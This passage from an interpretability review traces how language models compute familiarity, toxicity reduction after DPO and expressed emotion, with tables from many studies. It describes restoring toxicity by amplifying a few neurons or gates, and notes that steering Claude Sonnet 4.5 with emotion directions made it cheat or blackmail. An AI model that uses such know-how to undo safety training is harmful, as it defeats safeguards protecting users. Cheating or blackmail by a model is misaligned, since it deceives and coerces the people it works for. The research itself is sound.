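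The direction is therefore closer to representing the first word of the reply than to representing familiarity. The opening feature was also active on 49% of the wrongly answered questions, so its activation alone doesn't determine whether the model declines.

Kazei searched all 32,768 features for a counterpart that marks wrong answers and found none. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topics, phrasing and formatting. The search covered only one autoencoder at one layer, and it captured only about half of the variation in these activations, so it could have missed such a marker. Ferrando and colleagues did find a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that somewhat predicted wrong answers, with an AUC of 0.73, and is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation".

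From these results, Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and declines only when a specific signal is present, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Claude, but this seems doubtful for the smaller chat model, which declined only a third of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training determines the default. Consistent with this, Llama's developers described a stage that taught it to decline questions it gets wrong. The comparison involves only a few small models, which also differ in other ways.

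### What computes familiarity

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, come closest to measuring which components write a familiarity direction. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. They computed the direction from the unembedding matrix by taking the average row for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracting the average row for confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". At the last token of the prompt, the projections onto this direction for invented and real entities differed by 49.8. MLP layers contributed 42.3 of this difference and attention layers 7.5. Each layer from 18 to 25 added about 5 to 7.

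The contributions to this direction appear to be spread across the late MLP layers, but the measurement has problems. The paper reports a difference of about 0.01 at any single MLP layer's output, which doesn't fit contributions of 5 to 7 per layer unless the two figures use different scales. The direction also concerns the opening of the reply, so the late layers may be converting a familiarity signal into words rather than computing it. In the base model, real entities projected further along this direction than invented ones, the reverse of the chat model. The entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found in the base model must therefore be a different signal.

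Only attention can bring the difference between known and invented entities to the last tokens of the prompt, as at the final "is" of the film reviews. Galeone and colleagues found that the model still declined questions about invented entities when they set the output of all attention layers from 17 onwards to zero, though they tested only 20 questions of each kind. Doing so from layer 13 onwards ruined its answers to both kinds. The information had apparently reached the end of the prompt by about layer 16, before most of the MLP contributions.

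Signs of familiarity appear much earlier. A probe on the output of a single head, 9.2, separated invented entities from real ones perfectly, and common from obscure real ones almost perfectly. Even before any layer had run, the length of the embedding vector at the entity's token distinguished invented from real entities with 83% accuracy, so part of the signal may come from unusual fragments in names like "Norlandia". Brzezinka's results suggest that many heads are involved. In a ranking of the heads in the Bielik models by how well the spread of their attention distinguished known names, only one or two heads were in the top 20 for all four kinds of entity. However, this measures where heads attend, not what they write along a direction.

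Neurons that respond to individual entities are another possible source. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for MLP neurons that are strongly and consistently active across different prompts about the same person or place. For 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top-ranked neurons were in layers 0 to 5. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of normal but left its recall of facts about Donald Trump almost unchanged. The same neuron ranked first for most misspellings of Obama's name. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind.

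Yona and colleagues also replaced names with a placeholder and activated the named entity's neuron at the placeholder. On 109 questions that the model could answer from the name, this put a correct answer among the five most likely next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron. The evidence was weaker in the other six models they tested.

They did not connect these neurons to the features for known and unknown names, but a connection would fit the Anthropic graphs, in which features specific to Michael Jordan activate general known-entity features. If each neuron's output contributed to the familiarity direction, one or two neurons could supply much of the signal for a given name. Averaging over many names would hide their contribution, as it can hide that of the topic features that trigger refusal.

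## Toxicity and the neurons changed by safety training

Most of the work on truth, refusal and familiarity compares a model's activations on two kinds of prompt. Research on toxic language has also compared a model before and after it was trained to avoid such language, to find which MLP neurons came to write less along a toxicity direction. The first such study identified a small set of neurons. A second study measured every MLP neuron and found that neurons like these explained at most a quarter of the reduction in toxicity.

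### Neurons that line up with a toxicity probe

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Andrew Lee, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They used 561,808 comments labeled for toxicity and gave the probe the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's direction. The top neurons raise the logits of curses, insults and sexual terms through the unembedding.

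Next, they had the model continue 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity rating. Subtracting the output vector of one neuron in layer 19 from the last layer's residual stream lowered the score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. These subtractions test how the model uses the vectors, but not which components write them. Better evidence that MLP layers matter comes from 295 prompts that led GPT-2 to predict one particular swear word, where the layers that raised the word's probability most were all MLP layers.

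Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used to make the model less toxic, trains on pairs of continuations of the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. DPO compares both probabilities with the original model's, which discourages large changes.

The safety training used 24,576 pairs of continuations of sentences from Wikipedia. In each pair, GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation normally and the other with its activations pushed towards the toxicity probe. Because the probe helped to define what the training removed, we would expect the projection onto it to fall.

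### Bypassing the toxic neurons

Safety training lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed its weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training, and the toxic neurons kept their output vectors. Their activations fell because the residual stream reaching them had shifted and matched their input vectors less closely.

The shift came indirectly from many neurons in earlier layers. GPT-2's neurons have slightly negative activations when they are inactive. If training changes an inactive neuron's output vector by −0.02 along the direction of the shift, and the neuron's activation is −0.1, the neuron adds 0.002 along that direction. A thousand such neurons add 2.

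Lee, Bai and colleagues concluded that DPO leaves a model's ability to produce toxic text in place and shifts the residual stream to bypass it. To test this, they multiplied the input vectors of seven toxic neurons in the trained model by ten, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458. In Llama-2-7B, training switched toxic neurons off mainly through their gates, one of the two values that determine a gated neuron's activation. Setting eight of these gates to 1 raised the score from 0.138 to 0.217, about a third of the way back to the 0.359 measured before training.

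These tests show that a few neurons are enough to bring toxicity back, but not that training reduced toxicity by lowering their activations. A tenfold increase in a toxic neuron's activation could make any model more toxic, however its toxicity had been reduced.

### Measuring every neuron

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation in GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Andrew Lee is a co-author. They trained a toxicity probe for each model, again on the last layer, and measured how much less toxicity each neuron writes after DPO:

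$$\Delta_i=\hat d\cdot\left(m_i v_i-m_i' v_i'\right)$$

Here $\hat d$ is the probe's unit direction, $m_i$ and $v_i$ are the neuron's average activation and output vector before training, and $m_i'$ and $v_i'$ are their values afterwards. The averages are over 1,199 prompts, with 20 generated tokens for each. If $v_i\cdot\hat d$ stays at 0.2 and the average activation falls from 0.50 to 0.40, then $\Delta_i=0.02$. The formula is direct attribution applied to the difference between two models. It covers only MLP neurons, although DPO also changes attention heads slightly.

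They then patched neurons in the original model, setting their activations to match those in the trained model. Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with the probe produced 23.9% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. When they counted neurons as toxic only if their output vectors promote recognisably toxic words, each model had between 3 and 59 toxic neurons, and patching them produced 0.4% to 19.7% of the reduction.

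The 256 neurons make up 0.26% of GPT-2's neurons, and their share of the effect is about 90 times that. But in every model, most of the effect comes from elsewhere.

### Two large sums that nearly cancel

After DPO, 58% of GPT-2's neurons and 52% to 53% of those in the other three models write less along the toxicity direction, and the rest write more. In each layer, the total decrease is only somewhat larger than the total increase.

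With so many neurons, a small majority changing towards less toxicity is enough to reduce it overall. Suppose 240,000 neurons each change by 0.001, 52% of them towards less toxicity. The decreases add up to 124.8 and the increases to 115.2, a net reduction of 9.6.

Because the increases and decreases nearly cancel, one group's share depends on whether one divides by the net change, as with head A in the earlier worked example. If a small set of neurons among the 240,000 writes 2.0 less, it accounts for 1.6% of the total decrease but 21% of the net reduction. A difference in denominator may be one reason why the share attributed to toxic neurons differs between versions of the study. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an early version, attributes 31.8% of the reduction in projection to them, while another, *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO* (2024), attributes 4.9%.

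Even a random change to a model would make about half its neurons write less along any given direction. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.001 to 0.004) between how much a neuron's activation changed and how closely its output vector matched the probe, and describe the changes as largely random. So many neurons' contributions may have little to do with toxicity. Repeating the calculation with a random direction would show how large the two sums are when no concept is involved.

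### Four groups of neurons

To explain the net reduction, they sorted the neurons that write less toxicity into four groups, by whether the output vector points along the probe or against it and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. For each group, the table gives an invented example and the group's share of these neurons.

| Output vector and activation | $v\cdot\hat d$ | Activation, before → after | Toxicity written, before → after | Share in GPT-2 | Share in the other models |
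|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive | 0.2 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 6.9% | 25–30% |
| Toxic, negative | 0.2 | −0.10 → −0.15 | −0.02 → −0.03 | 39.1% | 20–24% |
| Anti-toxic, positive | −0.2 | 0.50 → 0.60 | −0.10 → −0.12 | 3.2% | 20–25% |
| Anti-toxic, negative | −0.2 | −0.10 → −0.05 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 50.9% | 26–30% |

The 2024 explanation covered only toxic output vectors with positive activations. In GPT-2, the largest group is neurons whose output vectors point against the probe but whose activations are negative, so they add a little toxicity. About 87% of GPT-2's neurons have negative activations on these prompts, compared with half in the other models. The label "anti-toxic" describes only the direction of a neuron's output vector relative to the probe. Reversing some of these vectors gives vectors that promote curses, but the originals don't necessarily promote politeness.

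Yang and colleagues observe that activations fall in the toxic groups and rise in the anti-toxic ones. This follows from how they chose the groups, which include only neurons that write less toxicity after training. When a neuron's output vector stays nearly the same, it can write less toxicity only if its activation falls for a toxic vector or rises for an anti-toxic one. The activations of the neurons they left out moved in the opposite direction.

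Patching is a more informative test. The table shows toxicity scores after patching neurons in the original model. The 2024 scores came from a different automatic rater, so the two sets aren't comparable.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most aligned with the probe | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
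| Toxic, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| The above and anti-toxic, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| The above and toxic, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| All neurons that write more toxicity | 0.853 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.611 |
| DPO itself | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. Patching should do better than DPO in every model, because it leaves out every neuron that moved the wrong way. The shortfall in Llama and Gemma suggests that something else, perhaps the attention heads, contributes to DPO's effect in those models. Patching also reduced the overlap between the models' continuations and real Wikipedia text, while DPO barely changed it.

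The four groups contain 57,501 neurons in GPT-2 and about 239,000 in Llama, more than half of each model's neurons. An explanation this broad describes diffuse writing but doesn't locate the source of toxicity. Projection onto the probe is still a useful measure, since patching the neurons that write less lowers toxicity and patching those that write more raises it.

The toxicity score doesn't fall in proportion to the projection, though. In Llama, the four groups account for similar shares of the fall in projection, but patching the first group lowered the toxicity score by 0.008, while adding the last lowered it by 0.113. These drops might be quite different if the groups were added in another order.

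### Small changes to many neurons

If DPO works through many small changes, it should be possible to imitate it without training. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons, those with the highest cosine similarity to the probe within each group, by 1% each. They shrank the writes that add toxicity and enlarged those that oppose it. The toxicity scores were 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, no higher than after DPO. The overlap with Wikipedia text fell somewhat in all four models.

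The method also worked with a direction that needs no probe, though less well in most cases. This direction is the average embedding of five swear words minus the average embedding of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "peace". The same 1% edits along this direction gave scores between 0.239 and 0.318. The scores and the probe may therefore largely measure swearing, and less obvious forms of abuse could depend on other neurons.

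"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" infers that DPO only thinly masks toxic behaviour and that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring it back. Its experiment with seven neurons in GPT-2 shows that some disruptions can, but it used neurons chosen for their toxic output vectors and scaled up their key vectors tenfold, so it isn't evidence about small disruptions elsewhere.

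### How many neurons are enough

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied safety training more broadly in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* and found a set of neurons between these extremes. They used DPO to train versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to avoid harmful replies, then ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, whether up or down, without using a concept direction. Patching the top 20,000 neurons (2.9% to 5.7% of each model) into the version without this training recovered over 90% of the safety improvement on the main test set and 71% to 82% on HarmBench. Patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

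Chen and colleagues' description of these neurons as sparse is compatible with Yang and colleagues' description of the changes they found as distributed. Chen and colleagues chose neurons by how much they had changed, whereas the set of 256 was chosen by alignment with a probe, which hardly predicts change. Chen and colleagues also used a training method that could only rescale activations, and they measured general safety rather than toxicity. The toxicity experiments show that 256 neurons are too few and that half of all neurons are roughly enough, but they don't show how well the 20,000 neurons with the largest reductions would do.

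The studies also differ in how they compare activations. Chen and colleagues ran both models on the same generated text. If Yang and colleagues let each model write its own 20 tokens, part of the difference they measured comes from the milder text the trained model had already written.

### One direction, one layer and one kind of change

Using a last-layer probe affects the attribution. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained toxicity probes at many layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Most pairs of probes from different layers had cosine similarities below 0.5, though late-layer probes agreed more closely. Projecting onto the last layer's direction may therefore understate what early neurons write. Yang and colleagues found that the reduction grows towards later layers, and acknowledge that the probe's position may partly explain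 this.

Toxicity may also span several directions. From 128 toxic output vectors in GPT-2, Yang and colleagues extracted three perpendicular directions, which promote strong curses, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of all neurons pointed along at least one of these directions and against another, and after DPO about 74% wrote less toxicity along one and more along another. Yang and colleagues conclude that one can't sort neurons into consistent groups this way. Most neurons also seem to have no particular relation to any of the three directions, since a random vector would point along at least one and against another with probability $1-2\times(1/2)^3$, which is 75%.

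*GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) both argue that layers share several toxic directions. This could be true even if the probes differ between layers. If the probe at one layer combines two perpendicular directions with weights of 1 and 0.2, and the probe at another layer combines them with weights of 0.2 and 1, the probes have a cosine similarity of only 0.38, although the model uses the same two directions at both layers.

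$\Delta_i$ measures a change caused by training, not how the original model computes toxicity. A neuron that writes 2.0 along the direction both before and after DPO scores zero, while one whose write falls from 0.02 to 0.01 counts among the neurons that reduce toxicity. The original model could therefore depend on a few neurons that write strongly, even if training changes thousands that write weakly. Neither study reports what share of the original projection the most aligned neurons write. The toxicity graphs of Palit and colleagues come closer to addressing this, since they trace a probe's score within a single model.

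## Expressed emotion

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, comes to reply in an angry, sad, happy, fearful, surprised or disgusted tone. They report that a few neurons and attention heads in each layer write most of the emotion, whereas tens of thousands of neurons write less toxicity after safety training. They repeated most of the work in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

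### A direction for each emotion and layer

The dataset has 480 short event descriptions. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 neutral scenarios for each of eight everyday themes, such as work and travel, and gave every scenario a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. For example, someone hands in a weekly report, and the manager praises it, takes note of it or asks for it again. The model was instructed not to use emotion words, so the events suggest a feeling only through what happens. A test set of the same size was generated the same way.

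Wang and colleagues ran each description with six instructions, such as "Always reply in anger", and kept the runs in which the reply's style matched the instruction (98.85%). They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after every attention layer and every MLP layer. For each event $g$ in the set $G$, they subtracted the average over the six emotions, then averaged the differences over events:

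$$v_e^{(l)}\propto\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\left(x_{g,e}^{(l)}-\frac16\sum_{e'}x_{g,e'}^{(l)}\right)$$

Everything the six runs share, including the event, cancels out, so a head that signals "use an emotional tone" in every run contributes nothing to any of the directions. The directions distinguish anger from the other five emotions, but not an angry reply from a calm one.

### Ranking neurons and heads

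To rank the neurons in a layer, Wang and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by the dot product of its output vector with that layer's direction. This is non-contrastive direct attribution, so neurons that write along the anger direction regardless of the instruction can rank high. For heads, they set one head's output to zero and measured how far the projection fell right after the same attention layer. No later component could respond before this measurement, so the fall equals the head's direct attribution.

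Next, they removed the top-ranked neurons from all layers at once on the test set and summed the projections across layers. In Llama, removing two to four neurons per layer caused most of the drop in this sum, and removing up to 128 added little. Removing heads gave a similar curve, while removing random neurons or heads had almost no effect. To test sufficiency, they left out the emotion instruction and shifted the activations of the top-ranked neurons or heads by the difference between their activations under one emotion and their average over all six. The projection rose steeply with the first few neurons or heads and then levelled off.

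### Joining the layers into a circuit

The circuit for each emotion has 560 neurons and heads, ten times the number of attention and MLP layers. Each layer gets a minimum number, and the rest go to the layers with the most influence on the final residual stream. To measure influence, Wang and colleagues pushed one layer's output along its own emotion direction and recorded how far the final stream moved along the average direction of layers 21 to 25. This measures how later layers respond to the push, but not how much the layer normally writes.

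Circuits for pairs of emotions had an average overlap of 0.056 for neurons and 0.454 for attention heads. Wang and colleagues infer that emotions have their own neurons but share attention pathways. The head overlap may be close to chance. If each circuit contained ten randomly chosen heads from the 24 in every layer, the overlap would be about 0.26 as a share of all heads in either circuit, or 0.42 as a share of one circuit.

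They then added the recorded activation differences to each circuit, with no emotion instruction in the prompt. The table compares this method with giving the instruction and with adding the emotion direction to the residual stream, by the share of test replies that GPT-4o-mini judged to have the intended emotion.

| Emotion | Llama, instruction | Llama, direction | Llama, circuit | Qwen, instruction | Qwen, direction | Qwen, circuit |
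|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 100.0% | 93.3% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| Sadness | 99.8% | 96.0% | 100.0% | 87.3% | 4.9% | 56.7% |
| Happiness | 97.5% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Fear | 99.6% | 96.9% | 100.0% | 93.5% | 0.0% | 40.6% |
| Surprise | 97.5% | 67.7% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| Disgust | 99.4% | 93.8% | 100.0% | 88.3% | 3.7% | 100.0% |
| Average | 98.96% | 91.22% | 99.65% | 91.7% | 32.5% | 66.2% |

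In Llama, the circuit reached 99.65% and the direction 91.22%. Nearly two thirds of that gap comes from one emotion, surprise. Wang and colleagues added the direction only in layers 11 to 20 but intervened on the circuit in all 28, so the comparison doesn't show that choosing the right few neurons and heads caused the higher score. Intervening in the same way on 560 random neurons and heads would have been a useful control.

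The Qwen result is much weaker, even though Wang and colleagues doubled the strength of the added differences. They suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions. The sadness circuit worked on 96% of bad outcomes but only 32% of good ones, so in Qwen it may mostly strengthen a feeling that the event already suggests.

### Does the loss level off?

Wang and colleagues write that Qwen shows the same pattern as Llama when they remove neurons. Averaged over the six emotions, their figures are:

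| Neurons removed per layer | Neurons removed in total | Fall in summed projection | Fall for random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 143 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 112 | 214 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 224 | 298 | 0.8 |
| 32 | 896 | 472 | 3.1 |
| 128 | 3,584 | 632 | 9.8 |
| 512 | 14,336 | 807 | 41.7 |

The ranking finds neurons that matter, but the loss keeps growing as more of them are removed. Removing four neurons per layer gives about a third of the loss from removing 128, and each doubling adds 70 to 95. This roughly constant increase means that a neuron's contribution is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the 100th neuron matters about a tenth as much as the 10th. A few neurons have large individual effects, but the many lower-ranked neurons contribute more in total.

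The evidence for heads is weaker still. Removing one random head per layer lowered Qwen's summed projection by 129, more than the 107 from removing the top-ranked head in each layer. Removing eight heads per layer lowered it by 323 for random heads and 512 for the top-ranked ones. Much of the effect apparently comes from the disturbance of zeroing heads in every layer, whichever heads are chosen.

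Several features of the method also favour finding a few strong writers in each layer:

- Each layer has its own direction, fitted to the stream after that layer has written to it, so the direction leans towards the layer's own output, as in Vicidomini's first measurements of truth directions.
- The summed projection counts the same write repeatedly. The directions in late layers are nearly parallel, so a write in layer 21 that survives to the end counts seven times, while one in layer 27 counts once.
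- Removing the same number of neurons from every layer can't show that only a few layers matter. Four per layer is 112 neurons, a tiny fraction of Llama's 229,376 but far more than a handful.

In Llama, where the loss did level off, later components may have compensated. Suppose the top four neurons in each layer write 10 in total and the next 124 write 8. If later layers restore 1 after the top four are removed and 8 after all 128 are removed, the losses are 9 and 10. The curve looks flat even though the next 124 neurons write almost as much as the top four. The instruction also stays in the prompt, so heads in every layer can bring the emotion to the last token again. Because Wang and colleagues measured only projections after removing neurons and heads, it is unclear whether the replies would have lost their emotional tone.

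### The emotion named in the instruction

The six prompts for each event differ only in the name of the emotion, so every difference between the runs starts from that word, even though the events contain no emotion words. The directions already separate the emotions perfectly at layer 0, where the model has had little chance to do more than copy the word to the last token. Some of the neurons and heads in the circuit may therefore carry the instruction, as the heads found with lying prompts may do. Driving the circuit can produce an emotional reply without the instruction in the prompt, but this could happen because doing so reinserts the instruction.

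Directions from labelled text avoid this problem. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses 7,417 comments that people labelled with one of eight emotions. It computes each emotion's direction by subtracting the average of the other seven classes from the average for that emotion. Such a direction represents emotion in text the model reads, which may differ from the emotion the model expresses.

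Models can recognise emotion in text that contains no emotion words. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes, one of which implies grief through a table set for two and a small urn. In six Llama and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters, probes separated these scenes from neutral ones perfectly. Accuracy at identifying which of eight emotions a text conveyed was 1% to 7% lower for the scenes than for texts that named their emotions. When Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on the scenes, the models named the scene's emotion more accurately, regardless of the source text's emotion. The copied activations apparently marked the text as emotional without specifying which emotion.

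### Neurons for recognising emotions

Most earlier studies of emotion neurons also tested whether a model recognises an emotion, not whether it expresses one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, recorded how often each neuron was active on nearly 300,000 synthetic dialogues, each with one emotion. They then switched off the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on particular emotions.

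The effects were uneven. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on disgust fell from 96.11% to 37.22%, while accuracy on happiness barely changed and accuracy on anger rose slightly. In the 70B version, accuracy on surprise fell from 93.17% to 73.83%, and accuracy on disgust hardly changed. Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons compensate. A simpler explanation is that they selected neurons by when the neurons are active, regardless of what they write. A neuron that is active mainly on angry text may write nothing that helps the model name anger.

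Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, selected neurons in a similar way and found the same puzzle. Setting the neurons to zero raised accuracy for five of six emotions in Llama-3.1-8B. Partially damping neurons lowered accuracy for all six, by 8 to 14 points. Zheng and colleagues attribute this drop to partial damping avoiding compensation. But they damped a different set of neurons, and they increased the damping whenever accuracy on development data did not fall, so the drop is weak evidence of compensation.

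Removing neurons has had more selective effects in models that process speech. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) switched off the neurons selected for a given emotion in three such models, which mostly harmed recognition of that emotion and left the others largely intact.

Wang and colleagues also describe the earlier results in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) as unstable across layers. That seems unfair, because Tak and colleagues found a consistent location in ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They asked the models to name the emotion in people's descriptions of real events, and copied activations at the last token from one description to another. Copying attention outputs changed the answer to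 the first description's emotion only in the middle layers, such as layers 9 to 11 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B. Copying MLP outputs had a similar effect slightly later. Tak and colleagues copied whole layers, usually five at a time, so they found where the model gathers emotional information but not which heads or neurons gather it.

Some emotions seem to depend on fewer sparse features than others. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) studied seven models with up to 12 billion parameters. On average, 3.3 features per layer accounted for much of the effect on each emotion's logit. Fear depended on the fewest and strongest features, while disgust depended on more, weaker features that were often active together with those for anger. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the selected features from the earliest layers changed fewer than 20% of the answers, compared with about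 80% for the last layers. Features that close to the output may mostly represent the answer itself.

### Traces in models that see or speak

Images can supply an emotion without an instruction that names it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct an emotional image and a neutralised version of it, with the same text. They subtracted the neutral activations from the emotional ones to get a direction for each of four emotions. They then patched heads from the emotional run into the neutral one and measured how closely the attention output at a middle layer matched the direction. The heads involved differed by emotion in the middle layers but were the same for all four emotions in the deep layers. The team also traced neurons through the key vectors of the important heads, which identifies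 what makes a head attend to a token but not what information it moves from that token.

The strongest case for a concentrated emotion circuit comes from speech synthesis. In *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied IndexTTS2, which reads text aloud in the emotional tone of a reference recording. They measured every component against one fixed direction at the last layer, so the target was the same for all layers. For each emotion, patching 23 to 27 heads and MLP layers, about 5% of the total, into a neutral run recovered 74% to 88% of the shift along that direction. Patching the same components from the neutral run into the emotional one removed a similar share. Thirteen of these components were the same for anger, happiness and sadness.

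The direction doesn't capture everything these components do. When Du and colleagues moved the stream along it far enough to match the components' internal shift, the pitch of the speech changed only 17% to 27% as much. The model also receives the emotion already encoded as a vector at the start of its input, so the components may only have to pass it on, whereas a chat model has to work out an emotion from words.

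### Larger models

None of these traces covers a model near the size of current commercial ones. Researchers have extracted 171 emotion directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and steering with them made the model more likely to cheat on tasks or resort to blackmail (described in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026). But according to *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026), that work didn't isolate the layers responsible.

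The layers where emotion vectors reflect how pleasant an emotion is may vary between models. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the extraction in two smaller open models, using stories that convey an emotion without naming it. In both, the main axis of variation among the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, reaching 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero until about halfway through the layers. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on the stories, and then largely disappeared.

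Venkatesh patched the residual stream in three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The effect of patching peaked 14% to 27% of the way through the layers for bad news and 53% to 66% for good news. The size of the peak predicted the strength of the response much better for bad news than for good news, which Venkatesh takes as a sign that positive emotion is more diffuse. Patching the whole stream can't show which components produce these effects.

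## Concentrated or diffuse writing across the cases

Siu and colleagues describe refusal as not diffusely encoded, while Reblitz-Richardson describes the writing of the refusal direction as distributed. Neither description is quantified, nor are most similar descriptions in the studies of sentiment, lying, toxicity and emotion, so comparing the cases requires a measure of how concentrated the writing is.

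### Two measures of diffuse writing

Let $c_i$ be the amount that component $i$ contributes to a projection. One measure is the half-count, the smallest number of components whose contributions add up to half of the total. The other is the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

It equals $N$ when $N$ components contribute equally and 1 when a single component writes everything. Larger values of the two numbers indicate more diffuse writing.

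Suppose one head writes 10 and ninety neurons write 0.5 each. The head writes twenty times as much as any neuron, so it stands out in any ranked plot, and a study that looked only for outliers would report it alone. But it contributes only 18% of the total of 55. Reaching half of the total takes the head and 35 neurons, so the half-count is 36. The participation ratio is $3025/122.5$, or about 25.

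*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) applies the participation ratio to the variances of activations, which are never negative, whereas contributions to a projection can be. If a second head in the example writes −8, the total falls to 47 and the ratio to about 12, although the positive writes are as spread out as before. Treating positive and negative writes separately is safer, as with the shares in the earlier worked example. *From Stories to Features* uses a participation ratio to measure how many coordinates a concept vector occupies. The median is in the hundreds, but this doesn't show that many components write the vector, because a single head can write a vector with hundreds of large coordinates.

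Few traces report either measure. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how models pick up labels from examples in the prompt, comes close. It splits the change in the answer's logit when the correct class flips. In a Qwen model, 14 heads carry half of the direct change and 46 carry 80%. In SmolLM3, 8 heads carry half and 45 carry 80%. For the refusal direction in OLMo-3, ten heads supply 45% of the heads' total and 67 supply 80%. In all three models, around ten heads supply about half, and reaching 80% takes several dozen more.

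### The cases side by side

The table lists the main traces. Swapping outputs between two opposite prompts counts as a test of both sufficiency and necessity, because it removes one state and inserts the other.

| Case and model | Unit traced | Share accounted for | Sufficiency tested? | Necessity tested? | How far back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 small | 9 heads | 75% of the change in the answer | Yes | Yes | Word embeddings |
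| Truth, 14 small models | Attention and MLP layers | Not measured | No | Yes | Layers around the best one |
| Lying, Llama-2-70b-chat | 46 heads | Correct answers rise from 4% to 83% | Yes | Yes | Layers 19–23 |
| Lying, Llama-3.1-8B | 12 heads | Wrong answers fall to the default rate | No | Yes | Words of the instruction |
| Refusal, four models | 10–13 layers | 50–63% of the direction, 88–101% of the behaviour | No | Yes | One step |
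| Refusal, OLMo-3-7B | 10 heads | 45% of what heads write | No | No | One step |
| Refusal triggers, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B | Sparse features | About half of the later refusal features' activation | No | Yes | Earlier features |
| Entity recognition, Gemma 2 2B | All MLP layers | 85% of the gap along a direction for cautious wording | No | No | One step |
| Toxicity after safety training, four models | 256 neurons | 2.5–24% of the reduction | Yes | No | One step |
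| Same | Over half of all neurons | 85–121% of the reduction | Yes | No | One step |
| Toxicity, Gemma-2-2B | About 190 sparse features | 60% of the probe's score | No | Yes | Input words |
| Emotion, Llama-3.2-3B | 560 neurons and heads | 99.7% of replies have the intended emotion | Yes | On the projection only | All layers searched |
| Emotion, speech model IndexTTS2 | 23–27 heads and MLP layers | 74–88% of the shift along the direction | Yes | Yes | All layers searched |

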